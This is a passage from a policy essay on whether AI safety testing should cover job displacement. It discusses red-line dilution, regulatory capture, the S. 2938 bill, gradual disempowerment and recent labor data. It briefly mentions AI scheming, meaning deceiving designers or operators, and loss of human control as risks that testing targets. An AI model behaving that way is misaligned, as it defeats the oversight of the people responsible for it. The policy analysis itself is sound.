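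### What a crossed threshold would mean

The third draft shortened the compulsory list and required companies to define measurable tiers for each risk on it, including one they considered unacceptable. Tiers remained optional for all other risks. CDT valued the requirement because it forced companies to commit to red lines and to plan for withholding a model, and CDT wanted the same protection for fundamental rights.

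Adding displacement would weaken red lines, because useful models would keep crossing them. Suppose a company develops ten models over several years. One crosses the threshold for biological weapons, and the company halts work on it. Eight others cross a threshold for displacement, and each time the company notifies the labor ministry and releases the model anyway. The new domain has reduced the share of crossings that lead to a halt from all of them to one in nine. An executive who wanted to release the dangerous model could point out that the company had already released eight models that crossed a threshold.

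Setting the displacement threshold very high would make warnings rarer, but the labor ministry would then learn of the problem too late to prepare. Requiring a halt at every crossing would keep the threshold's meaning clear, but it would block most of the company's useful products. A company doesn't face this choice with biology, because it can block the dangerous requests and still sell the model for other uses.

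A decision to halt also has to withstand pressure from customers, investors and the company's own managers. Almost everyone accepts the possible deaths of thousands of people as a reason to stop, but far fewer would accept that a product is unsafe because it saves employers money. If one safety team had to argue both cases, managers might start to treat all its objections as opinions about economic policy.

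OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is slight evidence against the fear that adding a domain would weaken testing for catastrophes. The company paused work on Astra over cyberattack risk only three months after adding manipulation to its list of risks for regulators. But its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, still leaves manipulation out. The longer list may have done no visible harm because OpenAI kept its stopping rules separate from it.

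The best supported form of the dilution objection is that adding displacement would weaken the meaning of "unsafe", although the support comes from reasoning and a few examples rather than measurement. If nearly every new model triggered a warning, the warning would no longer be alarming, and more money wouldn't fix that. The objections about staffing and attention are weaker, because a company can hire more evaluators and campaigners disagree about whether attention to jobs would hurt or help catastrophe testing. But the problem with "unsafe" arises only if displacement shares its thresholds and vocabulary with the catastrophic domains. A developer could report displacement results under another name, and the only required response would be to notify governments, while crossing a threshold in biology would still mean that work has to stop.

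## Would it open safety testing to political capture?

Displacement tests could end up serving the wrong people even if a developer gave them their own staff and vocabulary. Opponents call this danger political capture. People have reason to seek control of any test that can hold back a product worth billions of dollars, and a test about jobs would give millions of workers and their employers a direct stake in the result.

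### Why interest groups want regulation

The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler began with the fact that a government can do things no company can, such as seize money or forbid a rival to trade, so industries have good reason to seek regulation. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate it with him.

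One of Stigler's examples resembles a safety rule. In the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul business from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A truck does the same damage to the road in either case. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail trips were longer (so trucks competed with them less), and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The limits were partly meant to protect the roads, but the railroads' interests also helped shape them.

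Stigler expected occupations to use regulation for their own benefit, as industries do. Building unions, for example, had used building codes to oppose labor-saving materials. A displacement threshold that could stop a release would suit this purpose even better, because its official function would be to hold back labor-saving technology.

In *collective action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) explains why a small group can get its way against a much larger one. People in a large group benefit from a success whether or not they worked for it, so most leave the work to others. Suppose a displacement test delays a translation model by a year. The delay saves 50,000 translators $20,000 each, or $1 billion in all, and costs 100 million households $15 each, or $1.5 billion. Society loses overall, but a translator with $20,000 at stake may well go to a hearing, and hardly anyone would go for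 $15. According to the economics site ProMarket (2021), Stigler built on this argument to conclude that organized producers would beat unorganized consumers.

The same reasoning suggests that the AI company would be the most effective lobbyist of all. If the delay cost the company $300 million, the company would have 15,000 times as much at stake as a single translator, and it wouldn't need to organize anybody.

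Neither theory always holds. The sociologist Pamela Oliver and a colleague point out in *Paradox of Group Size* that very large groups, such as women and African Americans, have produced much bigger movements in the United States than small groups have, because they have more resources and more potential contributors. An assessment in ProMarket calls Stigler's best-known line, about industries acquiring regulation, an overclaim. Stigler's own evidence on occupations was mixed. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant.

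### What each captor would want

A displacement test might protect well-paid professions first. In Stigler's comparison of occupations, members of licensed professions were less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing because it raises their costs. Lawyers and doctors mostly sold their services to the public, whose members each had little at stake. If the same pattern holds for AI, lawyers would be better at getting protection from a displacement test than call-center workers, whose employers want to buy the model.

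A governing party could also use the test to delay a critic's model or hurry a supporter's through. It could publish a warning about one company shortly before an election. If it expected voters to blame it for layoffs, it could choose a measure that would show no problem. A government with a weak jobs record would therefore have strong reason to make the test useless, whereas opponents usually imagine capture as a way to block too much.

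AI companies might want either a weak test or an expensive one. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, a rule can improve safety and still favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples. Established drug companies can afford the US approval process far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

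*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this kind of influence because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Officials who know they lack expertise then turn to the companies for it. This knowledge gap is probably narrower for jobs than for most AI risks. A labor ministry has its own economists and payroll data, though it would still depend on developers to learn what an unreleased model can do.

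### A bill that lists jobs beside loss of control

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bring labor markets into federal AI testing. Both sponsors presented this as one of the bill's purposes in the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Hawley wanted to stop "labor protections" from getting lower priority than AI, and Blumenthal wanted a federal body to look for threats to labor markets.

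The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over, on request, any information the program needs, which may include the code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

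The department would test each system to collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which an AI deceives its designers or operators. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt to cause any of these also counts as an incident.

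The drafters defined a loss-of-control scenario in seven parts, but they didn't define "significant erosion" or a "healthy" labor market. One energy secretary might call the market healthy based on the national unemployment rate, while another might call it unhealthy based on how recent graduates are doing. Because the clause joins its items with "and", it literally requires AI to damage civil liberties, competition and labor markets all at once, which is surely not what the sponsors meant. Like California's single-incident rule, the list also fits displacement poorly, because it is about incidents and what a "given" system might cause.

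### What an energy secretary could do with it

The department couldn't reject a model for its test results. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval", but the text contains no approval step. A developer that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly on every labor measure.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Reason quotes, nevertheless called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". He has a point, because the bill doesn't define what it means to "participate", sets no deadline for finishing a test and provides no appeal of its own. A secretary who disliked a company could keep requesting more information as "necessary to carry out the program", and the company couldn't lawfully release its model until it had complied. Refusing for three months would cost at least $90 million. Chemical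 Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly calls the combination of compulsory information and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme", though it notes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate.

The labor clause widens this power. Testers need only the model and some biologists to estimate whether it can help someone make a pathogen, but to estimate its effect on labor markets, they would want to know who the customers are, what they pay and which tasks they plan to automate. The bill's list of materials is open-ended, so a secretary could plausibly ask for all of this. The information would be valuable to a rival company, and the bill has no provision for keeping it confidential.

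Other parts of the bill do restrain officials. The secretary can propose a new definition of the systems the law covers, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The bill provides no new money, which would limit the number of tests. It calls for outside assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. These would help expose a biased test, but the testing is classified, so most outsiders couldn't check a finding about jobs.

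The bill's greatest effect on labor might come later, through the plan for permanent oversight that the secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days and every year after that. The plan would have to cover standards, certification and licensing, and evaluate whether the tested systems could threaten competition "including in labor markets". Although S. 2938 wouldn't let an official block a model over jobs, an official could use the plan to recommend a licensing law that would.

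The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and in June 2026 Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and its prospects are poor. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Congress nor the White House was hurrying to regulate AI. The idea may survive even if the bill lapses, since Senator Blackburn's office has published a draft of a much larger AI bill that includes a section with the same headings. A separate House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also create federal oversight of frontier AI.

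### Using unemployment to win a ban

Some people would use job losses to pursue a different goal, a lasting ban on advanced AI research. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, want this ban because they fear that AI could destroy humanity. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban, but Sterri and Skjelbred think that serious accidents may not come in time and that anger over automation would work better. If AI put many people out of work quickly, labor movements around the world could demand that governments stop frontier research.

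The plan depends on the shock being sudden. If automation came gradually, displaced workers would find new jobs, governments would offer concessions, and people might blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", so they suggest that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, have to oppose measures that soften the shock, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income.

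They admit that this is "ethically dubious" and that mass unemployment could make catastrophe more likely, by increasing the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities or by bringing authoritarian governments to power. The plan would need some campaigners to speed up automation while others organized the workers it hurt, and might collapse if the public found out.

An opponent of an economic domain can fairly cite the paper as proof that concern about jobs may serve another purpose. But the paper is one philosophical argument, and there is no sign that any campaign has adopted it. Its followers would also have little reason to want a displacement test, because a test that gave labor ministries early warning would soften the shock the strategy depends on. Sterri and Skjelbred also think that a ban on deploying AI would at best be a temporary victory, because developers could continue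 their research during the ban. A threshold that stopped releases to protect jobs would have the same weakness.

### Companies that profit from automation

Supporters of an economic domain can make the same accusation against AI companies, arguing that capture has already happened and that the missing domain is the evidence. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that AI safety neglects the loss of human skills and addiction to AI, describes how a few technology companies dominate generative AI and influence what people understand by AI safety. On this view, a company doesn't need to control a regulator if it can persuade the regulator to use the company's own list of safety domains.

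The companies' financial interest is enormous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about ten times the combined annual pay of everyone in the 44 occupations covered by GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The two figures measure different things, and some of Anthropic's market may be new spending. Still, a company could hardly sell that much AI unless the AI did a lot of work that people are now paid to do. Karpf objects to industry self-regulation in general, but the conflict of interest is sharper for jobs than for any other risk, because a displacement threshold could cost a developer much of its business.

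Olson's theory also supports this side of the argument. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all rich and with similar interests. The workers their products might replace work in hundreds of occupations in many countries, and most don't know whether they will lose their jobs. If small, concentrated groups usually win, the most likely result is the current one, in which no labor test exists.

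That doesn't prove the companies left jobs out for selfish reasons, because the lists would look the same if they sincerely thought governments should handle displacement. There is some evidence that they are sincere. They track AI self-improvement even though it is extremely valuable to them. A company that wanted to hide the problem would also be unlikely to propose taxing itself, but in June 2026 Amodei called for better government tracking of displacement, incentives for employers to keep staff and, if the demand for labor falls permanently, income support that taxes on "relevant companies" could help fund.

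But supporting a tax that Congress may never pass is a much smaller commitment for Anthropic than accepting a rule that could stop its next release. Anthropic has published separate policy frameworks for catastrophic risks and for the economy. The catastrophic framework would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control or automated AI research. The economic framework covers jobs and relies on policies other than blocking models. There are good reasons for that division, but it also protects Anthropic's revenue.

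California's legislators and the EU Code's drafters weren't selling AI products, and they didn't require assessments of economic disruption either. This is some evidence against the theory that companies left jobs off the list of risks out of commercial interest, though the EU drafters did build on the companies' frameworks.

### Sacks against Amodei

Rules that leave jobs out can face the same charge. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, none of them about jobs: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had already mentioned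 in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

Sacks argued that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that it wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses use. If an assessment costs $2 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.4% of it on the assessment, while a startup with $10 million spends 20%. If the startup can't pay, the large company has one fewer competitor, even if the assessment makes people safer.

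Anthropic's June framework largely avoids this problem. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The startup in the example would pay nothing. But the framework also exempts smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long worried safety advocates. The gap could be even larger for displacement, because a small, cheap model could replace a call center without coming near either Anthropic's threshold or the one in S. 2938.

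Sacks thinks product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic". Liability would be harder for a large company to capture than a testing agency, because there is no single regulator to influence. But it would not address displacement, because workers lawfully replaced by AI have nobody to sue.

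The dispute shows that accusations of capture are easy to make but weak as evidence, because nearly every rule helps somebody. To show capture, a critic has to find a feature of the rule that helps its supporters but does little for safety, such as the truck limits that depended on the number of stations.

### Are jobs easier to politicize than weapons?

Opponents can argue that labor is a special case because people disagree about whether displacement is a harm at all. They can cite the Frontier Model Forum, which says that governments generally recognize the risks on its members' lists, while views of other AI risks may vary with culture. It says this "universality" makes the chosen risks well suited to technical assessments with defined thresholds. If the claim is right, an official testing for biological weapons has little room to introduce a political preference, because almost every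 government wants the same result.

The Forum doesn't cite evidence for the claim, which is only partly true of jobs. Governments around the world worry about unemployment, but they disagree about how much displacement to accept in return for cheaper goods. Setting a threshold for displacement would mean deciding how much to accept, a political judgment that setting a biology threshold mostly doesn't require.

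Vague wording is also a problem in the existing domains. Under S. 2938, an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers is in a loss-of-control scenario. A hostile official could apply that phrase to a chatbot that gave unexpected tax advice. Anyone who thinks "healthy labor markets" gives officials too much discretion should worry about this definition too.

The greater danger in testing for job displacement is selective enforcement. An official can simply follow the rule if only one model in ten crosses a biology threshold. But if eight in ten cross a displacement threshold, stopping them all would shut down most of the industry, so the official has to choose which ones to stop. Each choice would be lawful, and a company would find it very hard to prove that the official had singled it out for its politics. Outsiders could also repeat a biology test and show that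 the official had misreported the result, but they couldn't refute a judgment that the labor market was unhealthy.

Labor criteria are therefore more open to political capture than tests for weapons, at least when a failed test can stop a release. The difference between labor criteria and tests for loss of control is smaller, because those tests are newer and S. 2938 defines loss of control almost as loosely.

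### Designs that make capture harder

A good design can remove much of the danger, though each measure has a price:

| Design | Captor it mainly hinders | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results but give testers no power to block | Threatened occupations and governing parties | Nobody has to act on a warning |
| Write the measure into law | Governing parties | The measure may go out of date |
| Publish the methods and data | All three | Customers' information needs protection |
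| Set a deadline for finishing the test | Governing parties | A company can outwait an understaffed agency |
| Use several approved evaluators | Governing parties | Companies may choose the most lenient |
| Exempt small developers | Large AI companies | Small models can displace workers too |

The risk of political capture depends mostly on whether a test can block a model. A translators' association would have more reason to influence a test that could delay a model, and so protect a year's income, than one that only produced a useful statistic. Amodei wants the government's blocking power limited to the four catastrophic risks, with protections against "political favoritism". That limit would keep officials from using jobs as a pretext for blocking a model.

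S. 2938 requires the energy secretary to get Congress's approval before changing which systems the bill covers. Congress could apply the same rule to the definition of displacement, so that no secretary could switch from national unemployment to graduate unemployment in the middle of an argument with a company. Tests of economic disruption should be public, however, whereas the bill provides for secrecy. There is good reason to classify the details of a test for biological weapons, since they could help an attacker, but publishing a test of whether a model can do bookkeeping would pose little danger.

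The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal testing plan that combines a deadline with an evaluator who can't block deployment. If the evaluator doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model. This prevents an official from delaying a release indefinitely, but it makes the strength of the test depend on the agency's staffing. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

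In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that government authorize competing private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. With several evaluators, no single official could hold up a model, and Ball includes safeguards against evaluators competing to be lenient. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That incentive wouldn't work for job displacement, because developers face no lawsuits over lawful layoffs and so would gain no legal protection by taking a labor test.

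But Ball wants developers to tell the government and the public how people use their models, so that economists can study the effects on work. He lists this among the tasks a system for governing frontier AI should encourage, alongside testing for national security risks. A critic who saw a federal veto point in S. 2938 can therefore still support collecting much of the evidence a displacement assessment would need.

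## Do the objections hold if AI replaces most human work?

The objections so far assume a more turbulent version of today's labor market, in which displaced workers eventually find other jobs, usually at lower pay, and the government still has the money and motive to help them. Both assumptions could fail if AI comes to do nearly all paid work. Some researchers argue that job loss on that scale could lead to a catastrophe as serious as any that developers now test for.

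### From lost jobs to lost power

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that few people trust can't organize a recovery. This is Kasirzadeh's main example of an accumulative risk, as opposed to a decisive one such as a sudden AI takeover.

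Lost jobs are only one of the background harms in the scenario, alongside manipulation, security threats, surveillance and violations of rights. A cyberattack sets off the collapse, and frontier safety frameworks already cover cyberattacks. The scenario is a reason to watch unemployment, but it doesn't show that unemployment could cause a catastrophe by itself.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give job loss a larger role. They suggest that governments and markets serve people partly because voters and consumers make deliberate choices, but that a less visible reason may matter more: institutions need people to do the work. A government that lives on income taxes has an interest in healthy, educated workers. A ruler who orders the police to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If AI did the work instead, these constraints would weaken even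 if nobody set out to remove them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil and similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens and can therefore be less attentive to them. People might be rich for a while in such a world, but they would have little power to stay rich. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

The AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone applies this argument to the debate about jobs in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Richard Blumenthal suggested that Sam Altman may have been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. People mocked the remark, but Whittlestone thinks job loss and a threat to humanity's existence may be closer than they sound. Whittlestone's scenario depends on AI doing most mental work better than people,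 employers automating most valuable work, and people losing high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. Whittlestone calls these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

A reader of the essay replied that people keep inventing new kinds of mental work, such as computer programming, which nobody did 500 years ago. But new work helps only if people can do it better or more cheaply than AI, and a system that had mastered nearly every existing job might learn the new ones just as quickly. The assumption about losing control is easier to doubt. If a few owners or a government kept control of the AI, most people could still lose their influence, but to other people. That could be a lasting tyranny, though not the loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

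### Paying people who no longer work

According to the distribution objection, legislatures should handle displacement because they can tax the people who gain and compensate the people who lose. In theory, they could still do this if wages almost disappeared.

Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, of which $60 goes to wages, roughly labor's long-run share in the United States, and $40 goes to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, which raises $26 for public services and leaves workers with $42. AI then cuts total wages to $6. The table shows the tax rate on profits needed to keep public services at $26 and bring workers' income back to $42.

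| | Before | After, with the same output | After, with twice the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Wages | $60 | $6 | $6 |
| Profits | $40 | $94 | $194 |
| Tax rate on profits | 20% | 66% | 32% |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 3% | 3% |

Owners would go to great lengths to avoid a 66% tax, but a 32% tax would be lower than the US federal rate on company profits, which was 35% until 2018. If AI makes the economy much bigger, the loss of wages doesn't have to bankrupt the state.

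But the state would no longer depend on its workers. A government that got 97% of its revenue from the owners of AI would have to keep those owners content and could neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would add to the problem, because people would rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed them. Whittlestone similarly objects that a basic income gives people money to live on within the current system but doesn't settle how they would keep any power without jobs.

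Opponents can answer that retired people are powerful voters in many democracies even though they do no paid work, and that Norway remained democratic after it found oil. These examples suggest that votes can protect people where democratic institutions are already strong. But both come from countries that still need workers, including younger people to staff the army, the tax office and the power stations. No state has yet needed almost no human labor, so there is no direct evidence of how well votes would protect people in one.

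So the objection still holds as a claim about who should decide, but a legislature would have to settle the taxes, and perhaps the ownership of AI, before workers lose the power to put pressure on it. That doesn't justify handing the decision to an AI company's safety team, whose employer would be among those that gain the most.

### Could people reverse it?

Displacement did worst on OpenAI's requirement that a harm be either instantaneous or irremediable, because a government can still pay benefits and pass laws after a wave of layoffs. Near-total replacement could change that result, because people would lose the ability to make a government act and couldn't vote to get it back once votes had stopped mattering. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss "effectively irreversible". If they are right, the loss fits OpenAI's criterion better than the gradual financial scams on Meta's list do.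 It would still fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, since no single incident would cause it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides toward disaster with no meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to organize and fight over AI, which could slow its spread, reverse it or send countries in different directions. But Jedlička also thinks that this conflict could do more harm than the technology, and could start before the most advanced AI exists.

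Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, and they think AI could help governments predict protests and shut them down. Resistance would work best early on, while companies still needed people for most of their work. If a company needs people for 80% of its work, a strike stops production, but if it needs them for 5%, managers may be able to cover for the strikers. However, the damage would still be small early on, so fewer people would have a reason to join. Sterri and Skjelbred similarly predict that gradual automation wouldn't provoke enough anger. The harm could therefore become impossible to remedy, but people could prevent it before then.

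### What a developer could refuse

The refusal problem hardly changes. An AI asked to process invoices can't tell from the request whether the firm will dismiss its clerks, whether AI does 5% or 95% of the economy's work. Better alignment wouldn't solve the problem either, because in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from widespread use of AI to people being unable to afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

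Greater sacrifices for safety would be justified if AI replaced most human work. Withholding a whole model to save bookkeeping jobs would be excessive, but OpenAI already commits to halting development at "Critical" when the possible harm is bad enough. A halt by one developer would do little to prevent the replacement of workers, however, because employers would buy from its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies are tempted to evade limits on AI because the limits give up some of its economic value, and that countries adopting limits alone could fall behind others. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

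Whittlestone suggests the narrower measure of reserving some jobs for people because of the power those jobs carry, for instance in politics or infrastructure. Developers could help enforce this without guessing which customers planned layoffs. They can tell when a customer is an army or a court, and they could agree to sell it a system for drafting documents but not one for giving orders or deciding cases. The weakness is that governments would have to write the rule and would be among the customers it restrained.

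### Dilution and capture

The dilution objection contrasts job loss with catastrophe, so it is much weaker if job loss leads to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control and labor market risks in separate categories, but those categories are based on how a harm comes about, not how severe it could be.

The concern that constant warnings would make people take the word "unsafe" less seriously is also weaker in this case. Many useful models might cross a threshold for displacing clerks, but only an extraordinary one could do nearly every job. However, a threshold for near-total replacement might produce its first warning too late for anyone to prepare. It would also overlap with an existing domain, because a model that could do nearly every job could presumably do AI research, an ability OpenAI already tracks under AI self-improvement. An economic domain would be worth adding only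 if it gave earlier warning or provided information that the self-improvement tests don't.

Political capture would become a greater danger, with AI companies rather than workers as the likely captors. Clerks and translators who had already lost their work would have less money for lobbying and could not threaten to strike, while AI companies would be richer than ever. A government that didn't depend on workers would also have little reason to publish bad news on their behalf. A displacement test would then probably be too weak to stop anything, so anyone who wanted a strong one would have to establish it well in advance.

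### Measuring power instead of jobs

Opponents can accept the whole scenario and still reject a test for job loss. They can argue that the catastrophe is the loss of political power, and that job losses are a poor measure of it.

Suppose a country with 50 million workers replaces 250,000 soldiers, police officers and tax officials with AI. A test that measures job displacement would show little disruption, because only 0.5% of jobs disappear, yet the ruler no longer depends on people who might refuse orders. In another country, AI does half of all work, the citizens own the AI through a public fund, and they choose to work half as much. The same test would give an alarming result, although the citizens may be as powerful as before.

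Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in the courts, policymaking and the security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

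These measures fit the danger better, but they are far from usable. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. They also propose using the complexity of legislation to gauge whether people can still understand the law, but many tax codes would have looked alarming by that measure long before AI. Job figures, by contrast, come out every month. They might also give earlier warning, since people could lose their work before they lost their influence.

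Job losses are thus a poor substitute for measures of power but a useful supplement to them. But both kinds of measure mostly describe a country, and evaluators with a few weeks to test one unreleased model couldn't collect them. Kasirzadeh reaches a compatible conclusion. The recommendation for decisive risks is central control of advanced AI development, and for accumulative risks it is a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings.

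### The labor market in late 2026

US labor statistics show nothing close to the replacement of most human work. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). That rate somewhat overstates the health of the labor market because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and the labor force shrank by a million over the year. Some of that million may have given up because of AI, but others will have retired or left the country. Even if all of them had wanted jobs and couldn't find them, unemployment would be only about 4.6%, given a labor force of roughly 170 million.

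Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also few. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count covers only announced cuts that employers attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after workers leave. It may also include cuts that had other causes, since an employer may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak. Goldman also modeled the net loss, which it put at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The announcements also have not risen steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October.

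The calm could end with the next recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. One in 11 American workers is about 15 million people, more than 70 times the number of layoffs in Goldman's count. Displacing that many would be a severe shock, especially as displaced workers lose more when unemployment is high. But ten workers in 11 would keep their jobs, and the state would still depend on them, so the original objections apply to that future rather than the ones about lost political power.

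The strongest sign of displacement comes from hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month and ranks their occupations by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap would not show up in a count of layoffs, because employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

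Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. Critics have blamed interest rates and overhiring by technology companies, according to Fortune (2026). Neither fully explains the gap, which remains when technology firms are left out and kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. AI therefore probably caused part of the gap, but total employment in the same records grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In their summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they don't know whether these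 patterns will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

### Forecasts of full automation

A healthy labor market might give little warning of near-total replacement. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. While some tasks still need people, those tasks become more valuable because machines make everything else cheap. Eventually too few of them remain to employ everyone, so workers compete for what is left and pay falls.

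*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicts the necessary technology arriving by the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during that year and speed up the development of their successors. This leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best people at virtually every mental task. The date depends on that speed-up, so it would slip if automated research helped less than the scenario assumes. The scenario also describes only one possible course of events and doesn't show how likely it is.

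Job losses could lag behind AI's capabilities by years, because employers would need time to reorganize their work and many physical jobs would also need robots. Only 25% of American workplaces used AI when Goldman published its December count, although adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. The lag could be shorter than in the past, since AI that is better than any expert could help employers reorganize.

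If displacement began to spread through the whole economy, one early sign would be a gap among experienced workers like the one among young workers. Another would be a lasting fall in labor's share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century.

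## Could economic disruption be assessed outside safety testing?

Rejecting an economic domain doesn't mean rejecting all study of AI and jobs. Most opponents would be content for somebody to do that work, as long as it isn't the team that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. There are at least five ways to arrange it, from the lightest to the strictest:

1. Labor policy alone: governments help displaced workers through taxes, benefits and training, and AI developers have no special duties.
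2. Published usage data: developers report what people use their models for at work.
3. A research category: developers or public researchers study which jobs AI could do, but no result triggers a response.
4. Notice before release: a developer tells the government which occupations a major new model is likely to affect before it sells the model.
5. A release threshold: a developer has to hold back a model that scores too high on a displacement test.

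### The July 2026 open letter

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized the best-known recent appeal on the subject, an open letter that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced on July 13. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the full letter, which is only a few sentences long. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and that the risks include large-scale job displacement, but they don't choose among the five.

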